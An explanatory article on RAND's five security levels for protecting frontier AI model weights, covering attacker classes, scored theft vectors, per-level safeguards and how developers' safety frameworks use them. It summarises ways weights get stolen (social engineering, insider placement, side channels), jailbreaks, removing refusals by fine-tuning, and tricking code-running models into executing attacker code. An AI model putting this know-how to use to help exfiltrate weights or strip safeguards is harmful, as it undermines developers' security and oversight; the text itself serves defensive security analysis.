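# Security Levels for AI Model Weights: RAND's SL1–SL5 and Their Use in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

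## Model weights, theft and the difference between hazard and containment

Security levels for AI model weights rate a developer's defences by the strongest attacker they can keep from copying a trained model. The best-known scale comes from RAND (2024), a US nonprofit research organisation. Its five levels run from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the most capable states. AI developers have since written these levels into their safety policies, and lawmakers and standard writers have borrowed them, changed them or worked around them. A level describes how well a model is protected, not how dangerous it is, so someone has to decide separately how much protection a given model needs. People who accept the same scale often disagree about that.

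### What a thief gets

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output using a very long series of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over a vast number of examples until the model does well at the objective its developer has set, as NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explains in its study of openly released models. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who can read the file can copy it. For a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day, the file runs to terabytes. Security specialists use the term exfiltration for the unauthorised copying of such data out of the place where its owner keeps it.

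Most people use a commercial model by sending text to the developer's computers and getting text back, without access to the weights. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains that this lets the developer update, restrict or withdraw the model, and see who is using it and for what. Many of a hosted model's safeguards, such as account checks, input and output filters, and abuse monitoring, run on the developer's machines, so a thief who copies the weights can run the model without those safeguards.

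Other safeguards are copied along with the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. But anyone who holds the weights can remove these refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. NTIA points out that customising a finished model usually takes far less skill, money and computing power than training one from scratch. Users of hosted models can also get round refusals, using cleverly worded prompts known as jailbreaks, but a developer who notices a jailbreak can change the model or close the account.

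In 2026, unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, with the help of information from a data breach at another company. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the incident back through Mercor, a recruitment firm that handles data from model developers, to a compromised software tool called LiteLLM. The owner of the computers hosting a model can shut out unauthorised users, but can't stop someone who has copied the weights from running the model elsewhere.

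Nobody can get stolen weights back, either. NTIA was writing about weights that developers publish on purpose, but stolen weights can spread in the same way. A hosting platform can take a file down, but people who have already downloaded it can keep sharing it by other means. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, also concludes that published models cannot be recalled and that users can bypass their safeguards. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, "and arguably two", in which a model among the most capable of its time had leaked irretrievably. It cites press reports on a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

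Very large models, however, tend to run in commercial data centres, and NTIA treats a model's size as relevant to whether takedown requests and other legal tools can limit its spread. A thief without its own hardware might therefore have trouble using a stolen model, though a state with its own data centres would not.

### Why RAND chose the weights

A developer has other things worth stealing, such as source code, training data and model designs. RAND gives two reasons for focusing on the weights.

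Theft is a risk because an attacker who steals a model's weights doesn't have to assemble the expensive computing power, data and improvements in method that went into them. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. An attacker who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND thinks an attacker might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. It put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), so a thief would have to generate more than 15 trillion tokens before the running costs matched GPT-4's training cost.

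The second reason is that weights are easier to guard than architectures or training data. An architecture is a small piece of information that an engineer can memorise, and many researchers and engineers need to know it to do their jobs. Much training data comes from public websites or commercial suppliers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it. Weight files, by contrast, are so large that a developer has a fair chance of noticing or blocking an unauthorised transfer. Staff and customers use the weights constantly, but hardly any of them need to read the whole file. A developer can therefore keep the copies in a few central places and let everyone else use the model through a narrow interface that returns answers but not the weights. However, customers expect the model to be online at all hours, so the developer can't simply keep it disconnected from any network.

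The risk argument for focusing on weights holds as long as training a model costs far more than running it. The feasibility argument concerns what a developer can protect, which may differ from what most needs protecting. RAND says that the confidentiality of architecture, data and source code is crucial to overall security, but leaves it out of scope. In 2026, it addressed part of this omission with a second set of security levels for algorithmic insights, the techniques that improve AI systems.

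RAND also excludes models whose weights are not critical to secure, such as those a developer has already published, because guarding particular copies of them achieves nothing. For other models, the need for protection depends partly on whether their abilities endanger the public, and RAND described the assessment of that danger as a nascent field. RAND defined the security levels but left others to decide which models belong at each level.

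### Frontier safety frameworks

Developers make that decision mainly in frontier safety frameworks, published policies in which a company says what safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. The central element is the capability threshold, a defined ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, that triggers stronger measures once a model has it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) counts Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework among the policies built this way, with thresholds that bring in tighter security and deployment controls. Thresholds are meant to settle the response before the ability appears, when there is less commercial pressure to approve a model. These policies began as voluntary commitments. By February 2026, a small number of jurisdictions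 were starting to turn some risk management practices into legal requirements, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report.

RAND had these policies in mind when it wrote its report. A promise of "strong security" above some threshold is of little use to outsiders who don't know what attacks the security would withstand. Companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their defences, and each security team has its own view of the threat. If one team's view is unusual, the consequences may extend well beyond the company. RAND proposed a common vocabulary so that a government or a rival could understand how strong a company's security is without seeing all of its measures.

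### Two scales and a rule that joins them

A policy of this kind has three parts that are easy to confuse: a hazard scale, which rates how dangerous something is; a containment scale, which rates how securely it is held; and a mapping, which sets how much containment each level of hazard requires. Biologists have used the same three parts for decades, and their version is a useful example because each part has its own name.

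The hazard scale in biology is the risk group. NIH (2024), the US National Institutes of Health, sorts microbes and other agents into four groups in its guidelines for genetic research, according to what they do to a healthy adult:

- Risk Group 1 agents are not associated with disease.
- Risk Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious, and prevention or treatment is often available.
- Risk Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease, for which prevention or treatment may be available.
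- Risk Group 4 agents are likely to cause serious or lethal disease, and there is usually neither prevention nor treatment.

The containment scale is the biosafety level, also numbered from 1 to 4, with 4 the most stringent. It describes a laboratory's working practices, safety equipment and building.

NIH tells researchers to start with the agent's risk group, one of four, and then carry out a risk assessment to choose one of four containment levels. The assessment considers the infectious dose, the route of spread, the quantity and, above all, what the researchers plan to do with the agent. The resulting level may be the same as the risk group, higher or lower.

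HIV, for example, belongs to Risk Group 3, but NIH recommends only Biosafety Level 2 for work with blood and tissue samples that may contain it. A laboratory that grows research quantities of HIV, or handles concentrated preparations, can use a Level 2 facility but has to add Level 3 practices and equipment. Industrial volumes call for a full Level 3 facility. The virus's risk group is the same in all these cases. Dengue, by contrast, belongs to Risk Group 2. Researchers may culture it at Level 2, but NIH recommends higher containment when they inoculate animals with it.

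Biosafety officials repeatedly have to insist that hazard and containment are different. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which sets out a draft policy to replace the guidelines, describes risk groups and biosafety levels as "related but not equivalent". It also asks the public whether risk groups are still a useful baseline, particularly when researchers genetically modify the agent. The World Health Organization has moved in a similar direction, and its *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* has laboratories balance their safety measures against the actual risk of the work, case by case.

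The three parts carry over to AI as follows.

| | Biosafety | AI model weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard scale | Risk groups, which classify the agent | Capability thresholds, which classify the model |
| Containment scale | Biosafety levels, which describe the laboratory | Security levels, which describe the systems that hold the weights |
| Mapping | A risk assessment for each experiment | A rule in a developer's framework, a law or a standard |

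The analogy is imperfect because biosafety levels mainly guard against accidents, such as a spill, a needle prick or a leaking air filter, while security levels guard against people who are trying to get in and will look for the weakest point. RAND therefore grades security by the type of attacker, whereas a biosafety level largely describes rooms, equipment and practices.

The AI framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has all three parts. According to passages collected in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a model that crosses G42's threshold for biological threats or offensive cybersecurity needs Deployment Mitigation Level 2 and Security Mitigation Level 2. If G42 can't reach the deployment level, it must restrict the model's deployment. If it can't reach the security level, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities. The stricter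 response makes sense for security because keeping a model from customers doesn't stop someone from stealing it.

G42's wording also shows how easily hazard and containment scales can be confused. It describes Deployment Mitigation Level 3 as "advanced safeguards for models approaching significant capability thresholds", then gives the objective as resisting sophisticated attempts at misuse. The level is thus described in terms of both the model and the adversary. If a company says it has reached "Level 3", a reader could reasonably think this refers to how dangerous the model is or to how well the company protects it.

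Rating hazard and containment on separate scales makes some disagreements visible. Suppose two developers each have a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and one protects its weights to SL2 and the other to SL4. On a shared containment scale, an outsider can see that they differ and ask each developer why. If each company used its own tiers and both reported "Level 3", outsiders wouldn't see the difference. The shared scale doesn't determine which developer is right, because that depends on how much containment a given hazard requires.

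### What to ask of each case

Developers, legislators and standard writers have put these parts together in very different ways, and three questions bring out most of the differences.

A security level can be defined by the attacker that the defences should stop, by a list of measures that the developer must install, or by the danger of the model being protected. A list is easier to check, but a developer can complete every item and still fail to stop an attacker whom the list's writers didn't foresee. A definition by attacker specifies what the defences must achieve, but it is much harder to test whether they achieve it.

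It also matters who chooses the mapping. NIH concedes that risk assessment is "ultimately a subjective process", so it requires the scientist to make the first assessment and a committee at the institution to approve it. Under the 2026 draft, the committee could lower containment for a Risk Group 3 or 4 agent only if NIH had already approved that lower level. A developer with a voluntary framework does not have to share the judgement in this way. It writes the thresholds, picks the security level for each, and judges whether its own defences are good enough.

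RAND's 2024 security levels grade protection against the theft of model weights. They don't cover protection against tampering or abuse through a legitimate account, or the secrecy of the code and methods used to build the model. A developer could in principle protect its weights at a very high level while keeping that code and those methods on ordinary office laptops.

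## How RAND built five security levels from five classes of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) bases RAND's five security levels on a study of attackers. It sorts attacks into five classes by the resources behind them, lists the ways of stealing weights, and estimates how well each class could use each one. It then defines the levels and assigns protective measures to each.

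An interim version had appeared in 2023. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* put its count of attack methods at about 40, and the final version has 38. The researchers interviewed 32 experts (their conclusion says 31):

- 8 senior information security staff at frontier AI companies
- 6 other senior staff at those companies
- 4 independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations
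- 6 government national security staff who specialise in information security
- 6 prominent experts from the information security industry
- 2 specialists in insider threats

Eighteen of the 32 experts worked, or had worked, at the kind of organisation the levels are meant for. They know which measures a developer can tolerate in practice, though some of their employers would bear the cost of any measure they endorsed. Fewer of the experts came from government. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public, so readers can't check much of the evidence behind the highest levels.

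### Five classes of attack and five levels

RAND's five classes describe types of operation rather than types of organisation. Nevo and colleagues call them operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and roughly specify the people, time, money, infrastructure and access available to each. Each security level is meant to stop operations in the class with the same number.

| Class of operation | People | Time | Budget, up to | Infrastructure and access at the start | Matching level |
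| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access to the target | SL2: can likely thwart most such efforts |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less skill and money | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure and no access, or an insider's access | SL3: can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
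| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, with skills that include espionage and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and the resources of a state | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

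An operation's size determines its class, and the class names are only illustrations. An experienced hacker who launches attacks at random counts as OC1. Many foreign intelligence agencies work at OC4, and the most capable states can run more than 100 operations of that size a year. OC5 covers the few operations that those states prioritize most. Whether a developer is secure against a particular state therefore depends on how badly that state wants the weights.

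The attacker's budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. OC3 and OC4 both have about $100,000 per person, while OC5 has $1 million. Besides more people and more time, OC4's advantage over OC3 is the backing of a state, which can provide legal cover and intercept communications.

These budgets also leave out whatever the attacker built earlier. A tool for breaking into the Chrome browser might cost an estimated $500,000 to buy or develop, but RAND points out that a state that already owns one can reuse it for much less. The budgets therefore understate how much more a state can do than a criminal gang.

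The numbers 1 to 5 rank the classes but don't show how far apart they are. RAND describes the classes as thresholds along a continuum, and some of the gaps between them are very wide. For example, an operation with a $100 million budget has ten times the budget of the largest OC4 operation. Of the five security levels, only SL5 is meant to protect against it.

The definition of SL5 makes a weaker claim than those of the other levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. The weaker wording suits attackers whose expertise is, by definition, years ahead of the public state of the art, since a defender can't test its defenses against methods it has never seen. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Even thwarting "most" attacks may leave many successful ones. If a state runs more than 100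 OC4 operations a year and its targets stop most of them, quite a few could still succeed.

RAND has kept these definitions. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprinted both the classes and the levels unchanged.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal weights

Nevo and colleagues use "attack vector" to mean a technique that gets an attacker closer to the weights. A theft may need several in a row. The researchers listed a technique if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world. Without such evidence, they listed it if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for uses that were not public. They left out attacks unlikely to help anyone steal weights, such as poisoning a model's training data.

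They then scored every vector for every class of attacker. Each score stands for a range of probabilities:

- 1 is a chance of success of up to 20%.
- 2 is 20% to 40%.
- 3 is 40% to 60%.
- 4 is 60% to 80%.
- 5 is more than 80%.

For each score, the experts estimated how likely a single operation of a given class would be to get closer to the weights by trying the technique on an average technology company with only the ordinary protections of SL1. For the attempt to succeed, the weakness has to exist, and the attacker has to be able to exploit it and willing to accept the cost and risk. Some techniques exist only to beat a particular defence, such as a tamper-resistant chip, and for those the experts assumed that the company had the defence.

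The 38 vectors fall into nine categories.

| Category | Number of vectors | One example | Its scores, OC1 to OC5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Finding and exploiting a "zero-day", a software flaw that nobody has yet reported or fixed | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Social engineering, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 |
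| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in the code that decides who may log in | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a forgotten, less secure copy of the weights | 2, 2, 3, 5, 5 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Tricking a model that can run code into running the attacker's code | 2, 3, 4, 4, 4 |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1, 1, 2, 4, 5 |
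| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Leaving an infected USB stick where an employee will find it | 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Corrupting outside code that the developer builds into its own | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or persuading an employee | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 |

The experts first gave their own estimates and then commented on RAND's tentative scores over several rounds. RAND also held in-person workshops where the experts could discuss the scores. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are rough averages that involve some judgement. If an expert called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out, RAND disregarded the claim.

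Experts differed little on ordinary hacking but widely on physical intrusion, supply-chain attacks and human intelligence, which academics study less and fewer attackers use. Most agreed that there was a lot of uncertainty about the AI-specific attacks. They also agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 could do than about OC4 and OC5, so the scores are least certain in the two columns that matter most for SL4 and SL5.

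### From a score to a level

Nevo and colleagues assign a security measure to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack vector it blocks.

In a side-channel attack, for example, an attacker learns a secret from what a machine gives off while it works, such as its power use, sound or radio emissions. Many experts think a full set of weights is too large to leak this way, but the key that decrypts them is short. RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with equipment that cost $3,000. The scores for side-channel attacks are 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3, 2 for OC4, and 3 for OC5. Measures against these attacks are therefore part of SL4, and a developer aiming for SL3 or below doesn't need them.

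RAND roughly follows this rule in its benchmark for each level, which lists the minimum measures a system at that level would need. For example, SL4 calls for protection against the simplest side-channel attacks, and SL5 adds more advanced protection. RAND says it also considered how the measures interact and how many layers of defence a system needs, and that it revised the lists repeatedly with the experts instead of building them by formula.

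The side-channel example also shows that a single score can change which security level includes a measure. If the experts had settled on a 2 for OC3, the side-channel measures would have moved down to SL3, and side channels were one of the vectors on which they disagreed most. An OC2 attacker could afford $3,000 of equipment, so money can't explain why the lower classes score 1. The experts presumably had other obstacles in mind, such as skill or getting close enough to the machine.

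Ten of the 38 vectors score above 1 for OC1. Another five first exceed 1 at OC2, 14 at OC3, eight at OC4 and one at OC5. If the levels depended only on these scores, SL5 would add nothing to SL4 except protection against a military takeover.

OC5 operations mostly use the same techniques as OC4 operations, but with a better chance of success. SL5 therefore has to be stronger against threats that SL4 already covers. The rule doesn't specify how much stronger, so RAND had to rely on the judgement of experts, who agreed least about OC5 attackers.

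### Attacks that only states are likely to manage

RAND draws a line between OC3 and OC4. It counts eight vectors that are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, though its summary says "about a dozen". The scores in fact give nine. Military takeover first rises above 1 at OC5, and these eight do so at OC4:

- putting a deliberate backdoor into an algorithm, protocol or product that controls access
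- model extraction, which means working out the weights from the model's answers to a very large number of queries
- side-channel attacks
- evading physical access controls, for instance by hacking cameras or electronic locks
- breaking into hardware designed to resist tampering
- armed break-in
- candidate placement, in which an agency trains someone who then gets a job at the developer
- organisational leverage, in which an investor or partner gains influence over the developer and uses it to get access

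Several of these attack vectors have little to do with hacking as most companies know it. Candidate placement is more feasible than it may sound, because many companies filter applicants by similar criteria, so a state can train an agent long before it chooses a target. RAND suggests that many companies may not have considered these vectors, since a developer worried only about criminals doesn't need to defend against them.

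But "infeasible" is too strong a word for a score of 1, which covers anything up to a 20% chance. People without a state behind them have clearly carried out such operations. RAND's example of an armed break-in is a robbery at a Chicago data facility, the fourth break-in there in two years, in which the attackers incapacitated the guard and stole thousands of dollars' worth of server equipment. Another of its examples is a group of activists who got into hundreds of thousands of Verkada security cameras. The scores mean only that a single operation of this kind probably wouldn't bring such attackers closer to a model's weights.

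The scores also reflect how willing attackers are to use a method. RAND says that seizing a facility by force is not too difficult for those with the troops, and cites the soldiers who broke into data centres on the day of Myanmar's 2021 coup. Yet military takeover scores only 1 for OC4 and 2 for OC5, presumably because it would be enormously costly and probably provoke retaliation.

Most of the analysis of states also assumes that the attacker is a foreign government that wants to copy the weights in secret. RAND warns that weights would be much harder to protect than the scores imply if the developer were based in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations.

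### One scale for many kinds of attacker

Attackers differ in money, skill, numbers, infrastructure and prior access, and Nevo and colleagues knowingly reduce these differences to one scale. By definition, each class has all the capacities of the classes below it. Safety policies need some such simplification, because a developer can't write "this capability requires SL4" unless the levels come in a single order. But real attackers don't always fit that order. A terrorist group might have far more money than a team of brilliant hackers but much less skill.

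RAND advises readers to find the class that fits best and then adjust for the differences. A security team can do that, but an outsider who sees only the security level can't.

OC3 is the hardest class to fit onto the scale. It includes both ten experienced hackers with $1 million and a disgruntled researcher who has neither their skill nor their money but can already access sensitive systems. RAND groups them because a robust defence against each takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. RAND defines the other classes by what the attacker has rather than by the investment needed for defence.

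The SL3 benchmark includes the measures against both crime syndicates and insiders, so a developer that can stop only one of these groups falls short of SL3. If one developer can stop only crime syndicates, another can stop only insiders, and both report SL2, the public cannot tell them apart. SL2 does not account for insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. RAND meant human employees, but AI systems that work inside a developer's network now raise a similar problem.

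The OC3 scores also describe a composite attacker, because RAND scored each attack vector by whichever member of the class would be best at it. The score for direct physical access to sensitive systems rises from 1 at OC2 to 3 at OC3, and the score for exploiting individual zero-days rises from 2 to 4. An employee is well placed to reach the machines and a syndicate to find the flaws, but few attackers would be good at both. Using the highest score is still a sensible precaution, because a developer doesn't know which kind of attacker it will face.

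### One attempt or many

Each score refers to a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises if many operations of the same class are likely. For example, an attack with a 10% chance of success scores 1, so under the placement rule it doesn't count as a threat from that class. But if ten attackers each try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

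Real attempts on the same company are not independent, because a defence that stops one may stop the next, and the company may notice and react. Even so, the rule can miss attacks that rarely work but that many people try. This matters most for the lower classes, since OC5 operations are rare by definition.

Other features of the scores make theft look easier than it is. An attack counts as a success if it gets the attacker any closer to the weights, and a thief may need several successes. If a theft takes three steps, each with an independent 60% chance of success, the thief has only about a 22% chance of completing all three. The imaginary victim also has only SL1 defences. A developer can use the scores to decide which attacks to worry about, but not to estimate how likely it is to lose its weights once it has reached SL3 or SL4.

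*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, which sets out a later method for modelling AI risks, borrows RAND's five classes of attacker but estimates separately how often attackers start a given sequence of events, how probable the sequence is and how much harm would result. A developer would need all three estimates to know whether its security was good enough, and RAND's scores relate only to the probability.

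RAND also gives reasons to think the scores are too low. Security experts probably don't know of every vector, and only a fraction of attacks become public. The scores also describe 2024, before attackers had the AI tools they have now. RAND marked seven of the 38 vectors as liable to change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific attacks.

### An older ladder for factories and power plants

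RAND was not the first to grade security by the attacker. ISA/IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the computers that control factories, power plants and other industrial systems. The International Society of Automation and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish it, and it has four security levels:

- SL1 protects against casual or accidental violations.
- SL2 protects against deliberate attackers with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation.
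- SL3 protects against attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources, specialist knowledge of industrial systems and moderate motivation.
- SL4 protects against attackers with the same means and knowledge, but extensive resources and high motivation.

The shared abbreviation can cause confusion, since SL4 is the highest level on the industrial scale but only the second-highest on RAND's. The industrial standards also give no headcounts or budgets, so two engineers could easily disagree about whether a gang has "moderate" resources. RAND gives figures specific enough to debate, such as ten people with several months and $1 million.

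The industrial standards also let an operator grade a system separately on seven kinds of requirement, including confidentiality, integrity and availability, instead of giving it one overall number. They distinguish between the level an operator is aiming for, the level a product can support and the level the finished installation achieves. RAND's scale has no such labels, so "SL3" in an AI developer's policy could mean either the level it is aiming for or the level it has reached.

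RAND mentions ISA/IEC 62443 as an example of a framework that can be concrete because it covers one type of system. General frameworks are less concrete. For example, the Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, leaves each organisation to define its own security requirements. RAND thinks this is reasonable for a company whose failures would mainly hurt itself, but wanted AI developers to share a vocabulary.

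RAND therefore chose fixed levels and listed suggested measures for each. It says the lists should inform a security team's decisions, not replace them, and it did not write them as a standard.

Operators who follow the industrial standards choose a target level by assessing the risks to each part of the plant. RAND's report has no equivalent procedure for an AI model, and RAND says the levels do not "in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required". The report does name some considerations, such as what the model can do, whether those abilities could threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether people can already get similar abilities elsewhere.

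## What each RAND level requires and where the experts disagreed

Each level has a goal (the class of attack it should stop) and a benchmark (RAND's list of the minimum measures needed to stop it). In *The AI Security Landscape*, Nevo (2025), the RAND report's lead author, counts 167 measures across the five lists.

A developer may be able to reach the goal by means other than the benchmarks. RAND describes them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expects them to need correction over time. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that developers don't have to copy the measures exactly but do need something comparable. Google DeepMind has adopted RAND's goals without the benchmarks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

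### One set of weights at five levels

The benchmarks are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 also needs to meet those for SL1 to SL3.

At SL1, a company keeps the weights mainly on a commercial cloud service, encrypts them as best it can, limits access to the relevant groups of staff and records who opens the file. RAND advises companies at this level to buy standard security products, because products they build themselves are more likely to introduce flaws than to fix them.

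At SL2, the weights have to stay on servers and off laptops. Staff log in with a physical security key, and the developer records every interaction with the weights, or with code that can reach them, in a log that nobody can edit. RAND says that centralising the weights in a limited number of monitored systems is critical at this level, but its detailed list still allows researchers to copy them to another server that meets the same requirements. The whole development team may also have access. Because of the log, an SL2 developer should know who has handled the weights, but any of those people could probably still take a copy.

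SL3 is meant to stop them. A central team manages a small number of copies, and nobody else can make another. Even authorised staff can't read the file directly, and RAND suggests three ways to let them work with it:

- They run only functions that the security team has checked. A function that returned a single weight would fail the check, because someone could call it again and again until they had the whole file.
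- They run any code they like on the server that holds the weights, but the server sends back very little, for example 400 kilobytes an hour.
- They work freely with the weights in a room whose computers have no outside connection, and they can't carry storage devices in or out.

Many existing workflows and tools, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model), meet none of these conditions.

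SL3 also requires multiparty authorisation, so at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Deliberately copying the full weights, for example to open a new data centre, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. The developer must also run an insider threat programme that checks every employee's background, screens those with access to the weights every six months, and trains staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of exfiltrating data. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

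At SL4, the developer moves the weights to a setup that is physically separate from its other systems. It uses hardware, such as cables with limited bandwidth, to restrict how much data can leave, rather than relying on software alone. This limit applies to every connection, whereas SL3 limits only some. RAND suggests capping total output at 5% of the size of the weights per year, or 50 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model, but says that setting the figure accurately needs more research.

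SL4 also includes confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is using it. Companies routinely encrypt data they store or send, but a computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and an intruder can copy it then. Confidential computing uses a protected part of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, which creates the decryption key and never releases it. This environment runs only code that the developer has audited and signed. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the answer, so an administrator who controls the rest of the machine should never see the decrypted weights.

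RAND wanted the protected part to withstand physical attacks as well. Graphics processors in 2024 did not offer this protection, so the benchmark lists confidential computing as a measure to use "when available". Nevo also warned Rodriguez and Harris against treating confidential computing as a complete solution. It doesn't stop an attacker from working out the weights from the model's answers, and the developer still has to trust the people who set up the system and sign the code.

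At SL5, the developer keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for copies that serve users. Several people must review and approve anything that leaves the network. If the service fails and the only quick fix is to plug in an outside device, the service stays down. Nobody, however senior, works with the system alone. If someone loses a key, the data it protects can't be recovered. RAND wants protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category of closely restricted intelligence, but the developer doesn't need accreditation.

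The lists also become stricter in ways that have little to do with the weight file itself.

| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security team | May be one person | Qualified staff on call at all hours | At least 24 people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger | About 100 people | Adds a dedicated team that looks for unknown flaws |
| Data centre | A standard cloud provider's | Guards, and entry only for authorised people | At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route in | No one or two people can enter without further approval | Several armed guards at all times |
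| Testing | Yearly internal review | Break-in tests by an accredited outside firm | An elite outside team with employee logins | Testers with a record against foreign intelligence services | No new test, but a constant search for flaws |
| Independent security layers | None specified | None specified | Two | Four | Eight |

### Why RAND thought SL5 was out of reach in 2024

RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". The main difficulty was serving customers. A developer can train and study a model on an isolated network, but a commercial model has to answer queries from the internet.

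RAND proposed a new version of the hardware security module, a sealed device that performs operations with a cryptographic key but never releases it. The new version would hold a model's weights, run the model and allow limited further training, but its hardware would prevent it from outputting the weights. RAND knew of no such device, and many design questions remained open, such as how to copy weights between devices when demand rises.

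RAND (2024) thought that the measures needed against the most capable attackers (SL5) might take about five years to develop and deploy. It doubted that companies would do this unprompted and expected that they would also need help from the national security community. Nevo later wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority state operation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since begun to turn SL5 into a standard.

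### Layers and gaps

RAND counts a layer of security as independent only if it would still protect the weights after every other layer failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and RAND treats the failure of one as a failure of the whole system. RAND requires so many layers because attackers at these levels are likely to have some zero-days, and so will get through some defences whatever the developer does.

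If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through any one layer, and the layers are independent, the chance of getting through two is 9%. For four layers it is 0.8%, and for eight it is less than one in 10,000. But if all eight rely on the same login system or administrator, a single failure could defeat them all. RAND gives no calculation to explain why it chose two, four and eight.

Layers also help only on the route they block. RAND warns that extra investment against one category of attack doesn't compensate for a gap in another. Suppose an attacker has four independent routes to the weights, three with a 5% chance of success and one, perhaps a forgotten copy on an old server, with a 50% chance. The chance that at least one works is about 57%. Spending heavily to cut each of the three better-defended routes to 1% lowers the total only to about 51%, so fixing the old server would help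 far more.

A developer can't average its security levels across categories of attack. If it has SL4 measures against hacking and SL2 measures against bribery, it does not have SL3 security overall, because an attacker can choose bribery.

### How two developers can both claim SL3

One developer might let its researchers use only functions that its security team has checked, while another lets 50 engineers work freely with the weights in an isolated room. Both arrangements are on RAND's list, so both companies could meet the SL3 benchmark. A thief would need to find a mistake in the approved code at the first company, or get a storage device past the door at the second. An outsider could therefore learn very little about one company's defences from evidence that the other's work.

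Two companies that choose the same kind of interface can differ greatly in how much data they let out. RAND suggests that a server with limited output might release less than 1% of the weights' size per year, which is less than 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. It also suggests giving each approved researcher one gigabyte a month and capping the number of accounts at, say, 50. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could remove 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the one-terabyte file.

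A third company might skip some of the listed measures, argue that its own alternatives stop the same attackers, and report "SL3" like the other two. RAND allows for such alternatives, and the company might be right.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. At SL3 they differed over details: some wanted a slightly stricter list, some a slightly looser one, and some wanted to add or remove a few measures. At SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about what it takes to stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

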